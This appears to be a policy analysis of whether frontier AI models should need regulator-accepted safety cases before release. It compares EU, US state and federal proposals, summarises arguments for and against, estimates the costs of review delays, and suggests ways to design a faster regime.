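The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Under its safety chapter (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), a developer writes a framework that justifies its criteria for acceptable risk, and carries out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that, before release, the developer must send a report on the model to the AI Office, which oversees these rules.

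Together these documents come close to a safety case, but the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and does not need the AI Office to agree first. The European Commission can intervene afterwards. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to demand access to models or recall them since August 2026.

Three American states have passed narrower laws. The table draws mainly on CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank.

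| Rules | Safety framework | Information on risk | Outside check | Accepted safety case before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes | Model report to the AI Office before release | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, published | Published | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, published | Published | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | No |
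| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, published | Published | Compulsory audit | No |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois audits begin in 2028. New York lawmakers dropped compulsory outside evaluation after fierce opposition, and California lawmakers added it and then removed it. A requirement that regulators accept a safety case would probably meet even more resistance.

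### Proposals to block a release

The federal government briefly considered requiring acceptance before release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS reports that a senior White House adviser then spoke of an order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". The order President Trump signed in June made the process voluntary. It invites developers to submit models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

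An older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, comes closest to compulsory acceptance. It would create a federal testing programme and bar developers from putting an advanced system on the market until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill relies mainly on tests rather than on a structured argument by the developer, so it would make developers wait for approval, as a safety-case regime does, without necessarily requiring a safety case.

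Most of the proposals from 2026 would let a developer release a model unless the government finds a serious danger:

- Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies.
- Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models, while developers could challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from Reuters.
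- Anthropic proposed its own bill in October. The government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).
- Three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. It combines safety frameworks and incident reports with emergency powers, and lets states adopt stricter rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026).

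Under these emergency powers, a developer can proceed until the government proves its case. Acceptance puts the burden of proof on the company, so a North Sea operator cannot start production until it has convinced the regulator. A slow regulator therefore delays the project under acceptance, but may let a dangerous one go ahead under an emergency power.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced in the House in July. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Those above $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months and refer any imminent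 danger to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. These duties would not require a developer to wait for a favourable report before each release.

The bill's safety standard is also looser than ALARP in one respect, because precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass without a cheap extra precaution that would make it safer, even though ALARP would require that precaution.

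### The argument for AI safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is the main early statement of the argument. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches an example for a model that anyone can use online. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model cannot cause such harm, and supports this with test results, experts' opinions and attempts by outsiders to misuse it. The scope allows for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model. If they improve more than that, the developer must write a new case.

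The figure of one in ten million is only an illustration, but it shows how much the argument would have to prove. If the risk is the same every year, one needs roughly 3 ÷ p accident-free years to be 95 per cent confident that the annual risk is below p. Here that is

3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million years.

Even a thousand similar models running at once would need 30,000 years to build a sufficient safety record. A developer therefore cannot rely on its record and has to show why the model lacks the abilities needed to cause harm or why its safeguards would hold.

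Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases over detailed rules because officials do not yet know which precautions work, rules are slow to change, and developers know more about their own systems than regulators do. There are also few frontier developers, and most can afford the work. But outsiders find a long technical argument harder to scrutinise than a public rule, and different reviewers may reach different decisions. Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases would be worthwhile for the highest-risk systems, but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work.

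It also describes uses for safety cases that would not delay a release. A regulator could collect them without the power to reject them, and learn how to review them before deciding whether it needs that power. Courts or regulators could also use them after an accident to judge whether a developer was negligent.

Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to add little cost for companies that already manage risk well. AI developers and their regulator could easily disagree about how much of the work is new, as pump manufacturers and the FDA did.

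### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, support safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the method. Most AI proposals use the safety case to judge whether a finished model is safe to release. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when development starts and use it to choose between designs. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence.

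For an AI developer, this might mean changing the training data to limit what a model knows about biological weapons, or considering before training whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The critics also found gaps in AI researchers' arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument that those results are sufficient.

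They warn that such documents could become "paper safety", as the Nimrod's safety case did. They also discuss an objection by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That answers the objection in principle, but many organisations that produced military safety cases did not work this way.

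The criticism is mainly about quality, but it also matters for delay. If a developer writes its case during development, the regulator can review much of it before the model is finished. If the developer starts afterwards, the finished model has to wait, as British trains did. Part of the review will still have to come at the end, because an AI developer may discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, whereas an oil company knows what its platform will do before building it.

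### Which historical findings transfer

| Feature | Older regimes | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 72 offshore duty holders moved to the 2015 rules | 5 to 15, as the drafters of the EU code assumed |
| Useful life | About 25 years for a production platform | Often only months before a better model appears |
| Knowledge of hazards | Failure records and established calculations | Few agreed tests, and no agreed standard for passing them |
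| Reviewers | Specialist inspectors, often too few | Government institutes and a few small private groups |
| Changes after approval | Occasional major modifications | Frequent updates, and new uses that customers discover |

The small number of developers should make a queue like the one for tall buildings less likely. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year, and each review takes six months. The regulator would have 30 × 0.5 = 15 cases open at a time, compared with 1,367 at the Building Safety Regulator. That number depends on where the law sets its threshold. The EU presumes that a model needs the strictest treatment if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the code's drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass that mark within a few years. If developers submitted 300 models a year, at six months each, the regulator would have 150 cases open at a time.

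Expertise may be scarcer than staff time. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and, like Britain's AI Security Institute, to approach specialists directly and pay them far more than government usually does. A regulator that hired inexperienced reviewers might make the kind of overcautious demands that Fingleton found in nuclear regulation.

The immature science is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in a blueprint for federal regulation, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of licensed verifiers, similarly argues that experts can learn a lot by attacking a model but cannot say how much testing is enough to call it safe.

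As with new medical devices, this makes review more useful but probably slower. Unclear requirements seem to have added months to device approvals, and a similar delay could use up an AI developer's lead.

Changes after approval are also a bigger problem for AI than for oil platforms. Three months' notice of a material change is reasonable for a platform, but an AI developer may want to fix a fault within days. The risk can also change without any action by the developer, if a customer connects the model to a new tool or finds a way around its safeguards. A single acceptance therefore provides less assurance about an AI model than about a platform.

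### How long could a developer afford to wait?

The cost of waiting depends on how quickly models replace one another. Suppose a developer finishes a substantially better model every four months, the review starts only when a model is finished, and direct rivals face the same review. At the 10 per cent annual discount rate used in the earlier examples, a three-month wait would reduce a model's value by only about 2.4 per cent. Losing sales to a competitor that did not have to wait could cost the developer much more.

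The most obvious such competitors are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), estimated in December that the best one, a Chinese model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The table assumes that open-weight developers face no review and keep releasing models at the same pace.

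| Length of review | Delay as a share of the four-month interval | Releases a year if each model has to wait for the last | Closed models' lead | Lead if half the review overlaps with the developer's own testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 3 | 3 months | 3 months |
| One month | 25% | 2.4 | 2 months | 2.5 months |
| Three months | 75% | 1.7 | None | 1.5 months |
| Six months | 150% | 1.2 | 3 months behind | None |

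The third column applies only if a developer cannot begin its next model until the regulator has accepted the last one, for example because it needs the income. A three-month review would then lengthen the interval between releases from four months to seven, giving 12 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.7 releases a year. Otherwise, the developer can work on the next model while it waits. It still releases three models a year, each three months late, and the delay does not grow with each release.

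The effect would be larger if the developer also needed acceptance before using a model internally, because until then it could not use its best model to help build the next one. But a rule that covered only public releases would not address the risks of internal use. The FRONTIER Act would address them by extending the verifier's assessments and the emergency orders to models that a company uses only internally.

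The estimates of the lead are rough. Raschka calculated the gap from benchmark scores, which do not capture everything customers care about. Many companies would keep paying for a closed model with better service even if an open one matched its scores. Open-weight developers can also train on closed models' answers, so delaying closed models could delay open ones too. If half of the delay passed through, a three-month review with no overlap would leave a lead of one and a half months.

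A one-month review would take about as long as the voluntary review that American developers can already request. But a six-month review, the normal length for a North Sea production platform, could leave the public choosing between an older closed model and a more capable open one that no regulator had reviewed. Some users would choose the open model, so the regime could reduce safety as well as delay closed models.

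### The arguments for and against compulsory acceptance

Opponents can argue that a slow review harms people who would have benefited from a better model, for example in medicine or computer security. Delay may also keep less safe products in use, as happened when safety approval helped to delay new British trains. If a new model resists misuse better than the one it replaces, customers keep the weaker safeguards until the review ends.

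They can also argue that the rules would favour established companies. The cost of documents is unlikely to be the main reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's first safety case costs $10 million and each later one costs $2 million. Nine models over three years would cost

$10 million + 8 × $2 million = $26 million,

or 2.6 per cent of the $1 billion in spending at which the FRONTIER Act's audits would begin. Experience would probably matter more. When the FDA relaxed its rules for some devices, companies with little experience of its procedures gained most. A new AI company would have to learn what reviewers wanted while its larger rivals could reuse arguments that had already succeeded.

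A start-up that builds products on an accepted model might avoid most of this burden, much as small North Sea companies could hire an experienced duty holder, but a start-up training its own frontier model could not avoid it. So the number of firms using AI could grow while the number developing the best models fell.

Supporters reply that safety cases leave developers free to choose their methods. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules and recommends starting with compulsory transparency. Safety cases can also accommodate fast change, and they make developers explain why their precautions are sufficient. North Sea companies adopted new technology under safety-case rules, but perhaps no sooner than they would have anyway.

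The argument that safety cases give companies more freedom is weaker for AI than it was for oil. Oil companies gained freedom because safety cases replaced many detailed rules. AI developers face few such rules, so requiring safety cases would add a duty without removing much. Developers would gain freedom only in comparison with detailed rules that governments might otherwise introduce later.

The supporters' best argument rests on that possibility. An accident could lead to a ban or a hurried law that also stops careful companies, as the drilling suspension after Deepwater Horizon did. Governments can also act suddenly without a disaster. On 12 June 2026, CSIS reports, the US government issued a directive blocking access to Mythos and another model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. A regular review with a known timetable might have been easier for the developer and its customers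 to plan around. But it might not have prevented the directive, because a government can restrict a product that its regulator has accepted.

The historical record supports opponents' warnings about slow acceptance more than it supports a general claim that safety cases prevent innovation. It also offers little proof that safety cases prevent catastrophes, because catastrophes are so rare. The possible harm from frontier AI may be much larger than from one oil platform, which would justify a longer wait if the review reduced the risk. Whether a review would reduce the risk depends on tests and arguments that are still at an early stage.

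### How to design a faster regime

The most useful change would be to begin the review before the model is finished. Developers could submit their hazard analysis, planned safeguards and acceptance criteria during development, leaving only the final test results for the end. The EU code already expects companies to run lighter evaluations at set points during development. A regulator could use those points to raise objections while the developer can still respond without much rework, which some North Sea design reviews came too late to allow.

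Clear criteria would also reduce delay, but they are hard to write while the science is changing. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety-case arguments into rigid standards, because that would remove the flexibility that justifies the method. A regulator could instead publish the arguments it has accepted and rejected, with its reasons but without sensitive details. Later developers could use these examples without having to copy them. British train manufacturers lacked this kind of help.

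The regulator could avoid reviewing every update in full by accepting a model within stated limits, similar to the allowance in Buhl and colleagues' example. A developer could then change the model without asking again if tests showed that its dangerous abilities stayed within those limits. The EU code requires a full risk assessment before a significant update, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. But it lets developers reuse earlier work that still applies. The FRONTIER Act leaves officials to define a "substantial modification". A broad definition could discourage small improvements most, as French labour rules did, while a narrow one could miss a minor update that makes a model much more dangerous.

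The limits would also need an expiry condition, because users keep finding new ways to use a model. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to report within seven days of finding that an earlier assessment was no longer valid. This requirement would be more useful than the resubmissions every three years that HSE abandoned offshore, because new information, rather than a date, would trigger the review.

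Thresholds can protect small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Laws in California and New York cover developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The FRONTIER Act would impose its strictest duties only on developers that exceed both a spending and a revenue limit, so a company could spend $20 billion on a dangerous model and still avoid them because it had sold very little. The EU avoids part of this problem by letting the AI Office designate a model below the usual computing threshold. For small companies with dangerous models, subsidised advice or lower fees would be safer than an exemption.

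A transition period can prevent a queue of safety cases when the law begins. But a period of two years, which North Sea operators had, could exempt several generations of AI models, so giving each company a deadline for its first safety case would make more sense than exempting models already on sale. The FRONTIER Act accounts for reviewer capacity by starting its verification duty a year after the government licenses the first verifier able to take on a client. But one verifier might not be enough for every large developer, so the start date should depend on verifiers' total capacity.

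A regulator could also approve the company rather than each model, as Britain did for train operators after 2006. The regulator would accept a developer's system for managing risk, and the developer would send a safety case for each new model but could release it without waiting for a reply. Only models that crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities would need acceptance before release. Most releases would then avoid the delay, and the regulator could concentrate its few experts on the models most likely to cause a catastrophe. The main weakness is that the developer would usually run the tests that decide whether its model needs acceptance, so an outside body would have to check them.
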